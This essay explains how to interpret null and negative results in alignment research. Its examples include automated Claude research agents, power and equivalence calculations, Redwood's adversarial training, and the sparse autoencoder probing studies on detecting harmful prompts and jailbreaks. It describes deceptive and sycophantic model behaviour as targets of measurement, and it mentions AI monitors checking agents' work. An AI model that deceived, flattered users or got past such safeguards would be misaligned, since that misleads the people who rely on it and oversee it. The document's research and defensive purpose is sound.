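So far an attempt has taken weeks of a person's time. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents did the work. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels, a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On a scale where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as training on correct labels, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

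At that price, avoiding a repeated attempt is worth much less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, puts the cost of a human researcher at $150 an hour. The 80 hours that the post saves in the example are then worth $12,000 if people would have repeated the experiment, but only $1,760 if agents would have done so. The 20 human hours of writing and reading cost $3,000 either way, so the post costs more than it saves if only agents would ever repeat the failure.

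The agents also need far less than 80 hours to test a method. In the August study, five agents worked on each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours and tested roughly 150 methods per failure, or less than two agent-hours per method. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training compute. A person who spends three minutes reading about a failed method uses $7.50 of their time, about as much as it would have cost to run an agent to test it.

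Deception was one of the ten problems, so the trainee in the invented example would now be competing directly with such agents. The agents' best method for reducing deception in a small model closed 82% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues stress that this works for failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. Much of what trainees study, especially in interpretability, is harder to score, and repeating an attempt there may still take weeks of human work.

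Agents also change the other inputs, because they can write up every failure with almost no effort and can read thousands. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents' logs record every negative result and abandoned setting by default, and suggest that a searchable version could save later researchers from repeating the same failures. Very few trainees document their failures as thoroughly as the agents in the August study did. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began, and could not change the description once it saw the result. A separate AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected any paper that left out details needed to repeat the run. The result then went to a shared forum with a copy of the code.

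Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to share findings: a database they could search by keyword, a more flexible search tool on a remote server, and a full copy of all the findings in each agent's own workspace. The full copy worked best. Agents could browse the local files and come across useful findings by accident, whereas with the search tools they typed in keywords and found only what they already knew to look for. Human readers have the same difficulty with failed experiments, since it is hard to search for an attempt you do not know anyone has made.

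Chen and colleagues tested the value of sharing by removing the forum in one set of runs on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users too readily. Without it, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. The drop is noticeable, but each condition was run only once. The forum also contained successes and working code, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from knowing about failures.

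Sharing did not stop the agents from converging on the same ideas. In the April experiment, agents without assigned starting points soon settled on a few approaches and made much less progress, although they still did better than the human researchers. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that giving each agent its own direction, even a vague one, helped a lot. In the August results, however, nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, and the variety of ideas had no clear relation to performance. When many agents try close variations of one good approach, much of the apparent duplication may be useful tuning.

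The agents' success did not immediately carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods from the April experiment, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They traced the problem to the first step, where the model's preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspected that they had asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they had tried only one simple format, and they listed richer formats they had not tested.

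The calculation of hours saved does not apply to this result, because nobody has shown that the method is a dead end. Posting it is still useful, since another team would know which step to change first. A reader who concluded from it that automated research cannot help with production models would have had to reconsider by August. Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

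## What can a weak null result show?

Suppose the trainee in the invented example counts 20 deceptive answers out of 100 from the model with standard training and 16 out of 100 from the model with the new training. The drop of 4 percentage points is not significant. The trainee was hoping for a drop of 10 points, from 20% to 10%, so a reader needs to know how often this test would miss a drop that large.

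### How often the test misses a real effect

The calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lands from the truth through luck. For a rate p measured on n prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). To compare two models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, squares their standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. If the true rates are 20% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is:

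√(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) = √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 points

At the usual 5% level, a measured drop is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 9.8 points here. If the method truly causes a 10-point drop, the measured drop will exceed 9.8 points only about half the time, so the test has a power of about 50%.

For 80% power, the true drop has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For 90% power it has to be 3.24 (1.96 + 1.28). The number of prompts needed for each model is then:

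80% power: n = 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.1² ≈ 196

90% power: n = 3.24² × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.1² ≈ 262

Twice as many prompts would have made this a reasonable test. Smaller effects need far more prompts, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the effect. To detect a fall from 20% to 15% with 80% power, the trainee would need about 900 prompts per model. Effects of that size are common. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for biases that language models do not mention, detected effects averaging 3.4 percentage points and used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs for each. Free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations, so a trainee can check the power before running an experiment.

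The trainee can also detect smaller differences with the same 100 prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt. Some prompts are more likely than others to elicit the behavior from both models, and a paired comparison cancels this shared variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, a value Miller uses in a worked example, the trainee's standard error falls from 5 points to 3.6 and the power rises to about 79%. Sampling several answers to each prompt also increases precision. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

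### When 100 prompts are worth fewer

These formulas assume that the prompts are independent, which is often false. A trainee short of time might write ten scenarios and reword each ten ways. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such rewording on a school mathematics test. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. A model that could solve one variant could usually solve the others, so the extra variants added little information.

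Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per source and ρ is the correlation between prompts from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7. If deception prompts were that correlated, the trainee's 100 prompts would be equivalent to about 13 independent ones. They might be less correlated, since on a test of software tasks Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.03 between tasks from the same code repository.

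The scoring adds more uncertainty. Many alignment researchers have another language model judge the answers, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the usual standard errors ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In Messing's applications, which included a safety evaluation, those standard errors were 53 to 70% too small. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had one judge score the same answers twice with the same instructions, and found that the judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in comparisons between versions of a model. That range leaves out the variation that Messing measured. A consistent bias mostly cancels when the same judge scores both models, so the trainee's comparison is probably more reliable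 than either deception rate by itself.

Standard confidence intervals are also less reliable for small samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), standard 95% intervals for one model's score on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The standard formula does worst near 0% and 100%. If a model deceives on none of 100 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the trainee could be certain that the model never deceives. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 0 to about 3.7%.

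*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also recommends explicit statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. A trainee comparing two percentages in an afternoon probably doesn't need these models, because independent prompts and an accurate uncertainty interval would fix most of the problem.

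### Ruling out an effect

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values that the data do not reject at the 5% level. For the trainee's 20 and 16 deceptive answers, the standard error is 5.4 points, so the interval for the fall in deception is 4 ± 10.6 points. It runs from a rise of about 7 points to a fall of about 15, so the method could still more than halve deception.

Medical researchers have made serious mistakes by ignoring such intervals. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the interval included differences in cure rates of up to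 20 percentage points. In another example, only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks had significant results, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The non-significant results had delayed recognition that the drugs saved lives.

Researchers can warn readers by reporting the smallest detectable effect, usually the smallest one that the test would find 80% of the time. Kaplan calculates it as 2.8 standard errors. In the trainee's experiment, it is about 13 points, a fall from 20% to 7%. Unlike the confidence interval, which shows what the data ruled out, the smallest detectable effect describes what the test could do before anyone saw the data.

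A researcher who wants to claim that there is no worthwhile effect can use an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that no statistical test can show an effect to be exactly zero, but a test can reject effects large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect of interest, then tests whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. They do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

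The trainee cares about a 10-point change, so the bounds are −10 and +10. The 90% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 13-point fall, which crosses the lower bound. The result is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to it, which Lakens calls undetermined. Inconclusive results usually take this form. If the method really does nothing, the trainee would need about 275 prompts per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point change in either direction, and about 1,100 to rule out a 5-point change. With 2,000 prompts per model and rates of 20% and 19.5%, the 90% interval would run from a 1.6-point rise to a 2.6-point fall, and the trainee would have a negative result. With 20,000, even a one-point drop would be statistically significant, but it would still be too small to matter to someone who wants to halve deception.

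Choosing the bounds means judging how large an effect must be to matter. For back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a threshold of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is where patients begin to say they feel slightly better. Few alignment measures have such a well-grounded threshold. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect, but a trainee with 100 prompts could then reject only very large effects, and the wide bounds would make that obvious.

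A null result can also be informative in only one direction. In *Two Kinds of Nothing*, Tan (2026) calls a null claim "bounded" if the interval excludes every effect that matters and "vacuous" if it does not, and notes that many results are bounded on one side and vacuous on the other. The trainee's result does not rule out that the method halves deception, but it does rule out a 10-point increase, which may reassure someone who feared that the method would backfire. Economists often miss the difference between bounded and vacuous results. Tan cites a 2025 audit by Fitzgerald of 135 papers in leading journals, which found that between one third and two thirds of the null claims could not rule out economically significant effects.

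### How far a null result should change a reader's mind

An inconclusive result is still some evidence that there is no effect, because a test that sometimes detects real effects is more likely to come out null when there is nothing to detect. Suppose that 20 of 100 methods like the trainee's halve deception and the other 80 do nothing. A test with 50% power at the 5% significance level would give null results for 10 of the 20 working methods and 76 of the 80 useless ones. Of the 86 methods with null results, 10 work, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the trainee's method works falls from 20% to about 12%.

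The same steps allow for incompetence. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that a bug in the trainee's code hides any effect. Then a working method produces a null result with a probability of 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.635, since a test with this kind of bug comes out null 95% of the time whatever the method does. The probability that the method works is now:

(0.2 × 0.635)/(0.2 × 0.635 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.127/0.887 ≈ 14%

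The table shows the probability that the method works, given a null result and a prior probability of 20%, for different sample sizes and chances of such a bug.

| Prompts per model | Power | No bug | 10% chance of a bug | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 16% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| 100 | 50% | 12% | 13% | 14% | 16% |
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 265 | 90% | 3% | 5% | 9% | 12% |
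| 400 | 98% | 0.5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The trainee's competence makes little difference with only 50 or 100 prompts, because the test is too weak to show much even when an expert runs it, but with 400 prompts competence matters more than anything else. If there is a 30% chance of a bug, no number of prompts can push the probability that the effect exists below 7%. A flawless test with 100 prompts provides about as much evidence as a very large test with a 50% chance of being broken. These figures illustrate Nanda's point that a failure means little without evidence of competence.

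Reporting only "no significant difference" also leaves out the size of the measured drop, which readers need to judge how likely the method is to work. The table uses only the fact that the result was null. If the only possibilities are no effect and a 10-point drop, a measured drop of 4 points lowers the probability that the method works from 20% to about 15%, and no measured difference lowers it to about 4%. But if the trainee had measured a drop of 8 points, which is also not significant, the probability would rise to about 42%. Any measured drop between about 5 and 10 points would be a null result and still raise the probability.

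*On Statistical Non-Significance* (Abadie, 2018, revised for an economics journal in 2020) argues that null results are often more informative than significant ones. A large study detects almost any effect that is not exactly zero. Readers who doubt that effects are ever exactly zero therefore expect a significant result and learn little from one. A null result surprises them and moves their beliefs about the effect sharply towards zero.

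The trainee is in nearly the opposite position. The test is weak, and readers already give the method an 80% chance of doing nothing. Of the 100 imagined methods, 10 that work and 4 that don't would produce significant results. A significant result would therefore raise the probability that the method works from 20% to about 71%, while a null result would lower it only to 12%. Abadie's argument fits a thorough test of a popular idea much better. If readers gave a method an 80% chance of working and it failed in a flawless test with 400 prompts, the probability would drop to about 8%. With 100 prompts, it would drop only to 68%.

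*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* re-examined 43 null results from a leading medical journal. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied greatly between studies, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

### Why "the method failed" is harder to establish

A trainee who finds no difference in one experiment and reports that "the method failed" is making a claim about every reasonable way of using the method after trying only one. The model may have been too small, the training data unsuitable or the training too weak. A single success would be enough to show that some version of the method works, but no single failure can rule out the versions that weren't tried.

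Suppose that readers give the underlying idea a 20% chance of being sound, and that a sound idea would show an effect in only one in three reasonable set-ups. By Bayes' rule, a null result would lower the probability that the idea is sound only to about 14%, even if the test were flawless and used unlimited prompts. The result would almost settle whether this version works, but it would be only weak evidence against the underlying idea.

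Lakens similarly argues that an equivalence test supports a conclusion about only one way of testing a hypothesis, and that a different manipulation or measure might reveal a meaningful effect. Sharing all the materials lets others judge whether the researchers designed the experiment well, but Lakens thinks the only remedy for someone who still doubts a demonstration of no effect is to repeat the experiment independently.

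Kaplan's study shows how much a single setting can matter. Kaplan trained a small language model on medical advice, varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, and tested whether the model became more self-interested on unrelated questions. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the rate of acceptable answers was only 1.2 points lower than for a model trained on good advice, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. The measurement had passed its checks, in which two samples from the same model showed no systematic difference and a model trained entirely on harmful advice scored clearly lower, by 12 points.

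Kaplan ran all of these tests with the model reasoning step by step before it answered. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than that of its counterpart trained on good advice. The earlier result was correct with reasoning on. Anyone who concluded from it that the harmful training had no effect would have been badly wrong, and asking a hundred times as many questions in that setting would only have made them more confident in that conclusion.

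Researchers with far more resources than a trainee face the same difficulty. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a system that would never continue a text with a description of someone getting hurt. It used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool a model and developers then train the model on them. Contractors looked for passages describing injuries that a classifier would accept as harmless, with software to help them reword the text. The training did not reduce the failure rate on randomly chosen text or eliminate blatant failures. After searching for about 40 minutes, one researcher found a passage in which a character's eyes exploded and he died. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury.

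The team could have announced that adversarial training does not work. Instead, its members wrote that they had not "successfully demonstrated a negative result", because poor choices in the training process could explain the outcome. They had several candidates:

- **Model size.** The classifiers were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. In a follow-up check, they accepted over 99% of the reworded passages that the team had held back for testing, although labellers had marked 79% of the similar passages used in training as injurious.
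- **Data.** Most of the examples were borderline, because the team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible. The classifier saw few of the blatant failures it was supposed to prevent.
- **Procedure.** The team updated the model only once while collecting examples with its final tools, so contractors could keep reusing tricks that more frequent training might have defeated.
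- **Task.** A classifier could fail simply because it did not understand a passage, which says little about whether a more capable model would behave safely.

The team drew a narrower conclusion that its evidence could support: researchers should not expect to get this kind of reliability easily while making many mistakes. It thought the project gave little evidence about whether a better-executed attempt at a more tractable task would succeed. When a reader asked why the team did not fix the problems and continue, one member replied that the main changes would mean almost starting again, and that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks. Finding out whether the method or the execution caused a failure can take as much work as the original project, so many failures will stay ambiguous even when researchers are candid about them.

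### What a positive control adds

A positive control can catch some of these problems with less effort. A post submitted to LessWrong in 2026 is an unusually clear example. LessWrong's automated filter rejected it as AI-assisted, because the author had used Claude to draft it from notes and results. The post is useful for illustrating the logic of a positive control, but not as evidence about how language models work.

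The author wanted to capture a model's internal state after it read a description of a skill and make that state permanent. As an easy first check, they copied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, from a run that included the description into a run that did not. If even a perfect copy of the activations failed to produce the skill, training the model to imitate them would be pointless.

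At first the copying seemed to work 54% of the time on one skill. But the script had misaligned the two prompts and had copied in part of the description, including the answer to a worked example. With the prompts correctly aligned, the success rate was 0% in every variation of the copying, which looked like a strong negative result.

The author then ran a positive control. Other researchers had shown that editing a model's activations to replace France with China makes the model name Beijing as the capital instead of Paris. This edit also failed in the author's procedure, on all four attempts. Four attempts were enough to be informative, because an edit that normally succeeds 90% of the time has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing four times in a row. The author found that the procedure replaced activations only in the final part of the prompt, which both runs shared, so the model could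 still read "France" earlier in the prompt. For the same reason, the procedure could not have transferred a skill description that came before the shared part.

The author withdrew the 0% results as evidence about skills and concluded that the idea was untested rather than refuted. In the Bayesian calculation, this corresponds to a 100% chance of a bug. A null result is then equally likely whether or not the idea works, so a reader who gave the idea a 20% chance of working should still give it 20%.

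The control nearly misled the author as well. An earlier version succeeded on all four attempts because the author had copied activations at every layer of the model and read the answer immediately afterwards, at a position the copying had overwritten, so the copied activations supplied the answer. The failure appeared only when the author read the answer a few words later, as in the skill experiment. A control has to go through the same steps as the real test, including the way the researcher measures success.

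For the trainee in the invented example, the value of a control depends on the sample size. If there is a 30% chance of a bug and the control would expose two thirds of such bugs, passing the control lowers the chance of a remaining bug to 12.5%. With 100 prompts per model, a null result would then leave a 13% chance that the method works, compared with 14% without the control, which hardly matters. With 400 prompts, the chance would be 3% with the control and 7% without it. A series of training sets like Kaplan's, from 1% to 100% harmful, is better than a single control with a very large effect because it shows how strong an effect must be for the test to detect it.

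## How were the negative results on sparse autoencoders produced and read?

The failures of sparse autoencoders have drawn more public argument than most failures in alignment research. Two trainees produced one of the main negative results, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited in March 2025 when it cut back its work on the method.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A language model represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations, which it revises at every layer. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the list has about 3,500 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated concepts.

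A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list in a form people might understand. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from z as accurately as it can, giving x̂. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe a common way to train both halves, which is to minimise:

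‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is λ times the total size of the entries in z, so a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Researchers call these entries latents and hope that each one stands for a single concept, since a sentence involves only a few of the many concepts a model represents. Some latents do seem to respond to one concept, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. But nobody has a list of the concepts a model actually uses, so researchers can't check whether a full set of latents is correct.

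The usual probe is a logistic regression trained on the activations. It predicts something about the text, such as whether a tweet is happy, by giving each of the 3,500 numbers a weight and adding up the results. A researcher can also train a probe on a few latents. Latents contain less information than the activations because the rebuilding is imperfect, so the usual probe should be more accurate when there is plenty of clean data. When data are scarce or misleading, however, the usual probe can fit accidental patterns. If latents are real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to do this. Researchers could test that prediction without knowing the model's true concepts.

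### The trainees' study

The work began as a two-week sprint in Nanda's MATS stream, on a project Nanda had proposed. The trainees, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, first published an optimistic forum post. Across more than 60 datasets and a range of training sizes, their latent probes beat the best ordinary probe 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, the latent probes won on over 40% of datasets. They called the latent probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

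A method that usually performs worse than the alternatives can still be useful, but only if its users can tell in advance when it will perform better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built their full comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* around this requirement. Their design, which they called the "quiver of arrows", imagines a practitioner with five kinds of ordinary probe: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the practitioner trains all five, picks the one with the best validation score, and evaluates it on held-out test data. The researchers then repeated the procedure with probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents added to the collection. The change in test score measures how much the new probes help that practitioner.

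Picking the winner by test score would have favored lucky probes. Suppose that ten probes are equally good and that chance typically shifts each one's test score by 0.02. The best of the ten will look about 0.03 better than it is, so adding more probes will seem to help even if the new ones are no better. Luck probably explains some of the trainees' early wins. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that latent probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. Once they chose by validation score, they could not reliably pick the better method.

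The study covered 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether a headline had run on the front page. Each probe's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Most results came from Gemma-2-9B, and the trainees repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with autoencoders from a different team. With ample, balanced data, the procedure selected a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The trainees had expected this and went on to test four harder conditions.

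| Condition | What the trainees varied | Outcome for latent probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding them |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain from adding them |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No better on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets, with changes such as translation into another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

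In the last two conditions, the validation data would have misled the practitioner, so the trainees compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression. In some conditions, the procedure chose latent probes for as many as 40 datasets, but the average score did not improve.

The trainees also investigated why the score dropped under the shift. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. They then asked a language model to rank latents by relevance and removed the ones that looked irrelevant. On two tasks this raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than it had dropped under the shift. So the main problem was that the relevant latents were too narrow, and the probes' use of irrelevant ones mattered less.

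### How the apparent gains shrank

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a more positive result. In October 2024, they wrote in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that probes on latents could compete with ordinary probes at recognising harmful prompts about bioweapons. They had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas the trainees had used only the values at the last token.

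When the trainees tried the same thing on a random selection of their datasets, the latent probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the latent probes now used the whole text, while the ordinary probes used only its last token. Against a stronger baseline, an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's ordinary probes had also used the whole prompt, but they took the highest value of each raw activation, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. Anthropic had also used a single task, which may have been one of the few that suit latents. The trainees could not check this because they did not have the data.

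Even at 19.6%, the latent probes won on only about one dataset in five, so the better baseline removed a sign of promise rather than an established advantage. A stronger baseline also changed the most exciting part of the first post, which concerned faulty datasets. One latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. The trainees thought only latents could have exposed this. As a sanity check, Nanda suggested running the ordinary probe over a large body of unrelated text to see where it responded most. The ordinary probe also responded most to punctuation.

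Similarly, a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences led the trainees to labelling errors in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample. Logistic regression flagged many of the same sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled examples, so it kept some advantage in this case.

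The trainees added a note to the first post saying that their results were now "substantially more negative" and that latent probes were not a useful addition after all. Kantamneni and Engels had wanted the method to win, and they say they were misled several times by promising results that vanished when they tried hard to find a better baseline. They still thought latents made it easier to find problems in a dataset, partly because a public website, Neuronpedia, already labels many latents. An ordinary probe might also miss a pattern that was only the second or third most important.

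### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had meanwhile run their own test of whether autoencoders could help with a task that matters for safety and that a researcher can describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which the user wants help doing harm, including prompts disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safeguards.

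The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single latent usually did much worse. Probes on five or more latents closed most of the gap but transferred less well to unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do best.

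Before accepting this, the team considered whether its autoencoders had tested the method fairly. Their training data had not included conversations written by the chat model, so the team retrained some from scratch on such data and adjusted others. Both approaches helped, but closed only about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on the rebuilt activations x̂. On familiar prompts these did almost as well as probes on the originals, but on unfamiliar ones the AUC dropped by about 0.04 to 0.05. The autoencoders were evidently discarding information that a probe needs to generalise.

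The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed because a latent for question marks separated the two groups so well. The team fixed this before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the fix biased the comparison slightly against autoencoders.

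When the team explained why it was cutting back, it guessed that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, but it did not call them useless or tell others to stop. It found the probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction, and cited the trainees' study along with other groups' failures to steer models and remove knowledge from them. The team's update still credited latent probes with an advantage when many labels are wrong, as the trainees' first post had, even though the paper had revised that conclusion and Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the paper and the update.

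### What the failures were evidence about

Sam Marks, who had called the experiments valuable, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from them. He thought that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better. In that case, the team had tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. The failure of that hypothesis would count against interpretability in general, in a setting where Marks saw little reason to expect interpretability to help.

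Bayes' rule shows how much this objection matters. Suppose a reader thinks current autoencoders are equally likely to be good or poor, and that a poor one would win such a test 10% of the time. If a good one would win 60% of the time, a loss lowers the probability that current ones are good from 50% to 31%. If a good one would win only 20% of the time, a loss lowers it only to 47%. More data would not help, because the problem is the choice of test.

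Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point, writing that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. For instance, harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. A commenter on the trainees' post had made a related argument that their choice of layer could favour ordinary probes. The trainees had used a single layer of the model for all the probes, and had chosen it because ordinary probes did best there. If the model represents a concept clearly only at some other layer, an ordinary probe can still combine thousands of weak clues, while a probe on 16 latents cannot. Someone replied that this could favour ordinary probes somewhat but doubted that it made a big difference, and nobody in the discussion had tested it.

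But some of the evidence bears on autoencoders specifically. A perfect autoencoder would rebuild the activations exactly, so a probe trained on the rebuilt version would lose no accuracy. DeepMind's probe did lose accuracy, mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Marks's objection is therefore strong against the win rates but much weaker against this measurement. Marks also proposed a test that would be fairer, in which people use their understanding of latents to decide which ones a probe may use. The trainees had tried something similar when they removed the latents that looked accidental. This produced modest gains, but they tried it on too few tasks to settle the matter.

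Nanda's reply was mainly practical. Detecting harmful intent is useful, and if linear probes can do it and autoencoders can't, that counts against autoencoders whatever the reason. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse score from autoencoders, but thought a large gap meant they had failed to find the right concepts. This is a good answer for someone choosing a tool, but it doesn't settle what Marks had asked, which was whether researchers should build better autoencoders or give up on the idea of a few sensible concepts.

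Other readers objected that the test ignored the main attraction of autoencoders. The researcher Tom McGrath valued them because they learn without labels, which McGrath considered the only way to learn something new. A commenter on the update thought it unfair to start with a human concept and search for it inside the model, since a linear probe is close to ideal for that. The commenter argued that the model might represent harm slightly differently than people do, and that a good autoencoder would find the model's version. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict what the model will do next, such as refusing a request.

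Nanda answered that people had originally hoped for a complete and crisp breakdown of a model's activity, not only discovery, and that the team had tested this stronger hope. The reply is fair, since the trainees and Anthropic had both proposed using latents as classifiers. But the commenters were right that the experiments provide little evidence about discovery. Even the finding that ordinary probes could expose the same faults in datasets is weaker than it looks, because the trainees ran that check after learning from a latent what to look for. DeepMind's team was also not sure that it would have noticed its question marks with linear probes alone.

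Nanda also stressed that the harmful-intent experiment was only one factor in the change of view. Autoencoders had done badly on several practical tasks and shown many flaws, and their few successes seemed contrived or were in discovery. Nanda found it awkward to present the overall judgement alongside a single experiment, and admitted that the team's own experiment carried more emotional weight. Team members disagreed about how much it should count.

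Several failures are better evidence than one, but these two studies were not fully independent. The trainees and DeepMind shared two senior researchers, and both relied mainly on autoencoders that DeepMind had trained for Gemma models. A weakness in those autoencoders could have affected both studies, though the trainees' replication on Llama and the failures reported by other groups make this less of a concern. DeepMind's update stated that the probing results would not have been enough by themselves to justify cutting back, but Nanda still had to repeat this in the discussion. The decision to cut back was more newsworthy than an AUC, so readers could easily assume that the experiment reported alongside it was the whole reason.

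Marks agreed that much of this evidence was reasonable, but argued that when a method unrelated to interpretability beats an autoencoder, the result should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the update, had already become more doubtful about interpretability in general.

### The method after 2025

The argument over discovery led to a clearer account of where autoencoders had failed. Peng and colleagues distinguish acting on a known concept from finding an unknown one. Detection, steering and removal all start from a concept the researcher has already named, and autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on these tasks. The successes came from open questions, such as which features of a headline predict clicks. Researchers have plenty of other ways to work with a known concept, including asking a language model, but few of them will produce a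 list of concepts that nobody thought to ask about.

The distinction fits the evidence well, partly because it was drawn up to fit existing results. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge a growing number of positive results on known concepts. Nanda has come to a similar view, and in a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, calls autoencoders "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations but says they perform worse than simple methods when the researcher already knows the concept.

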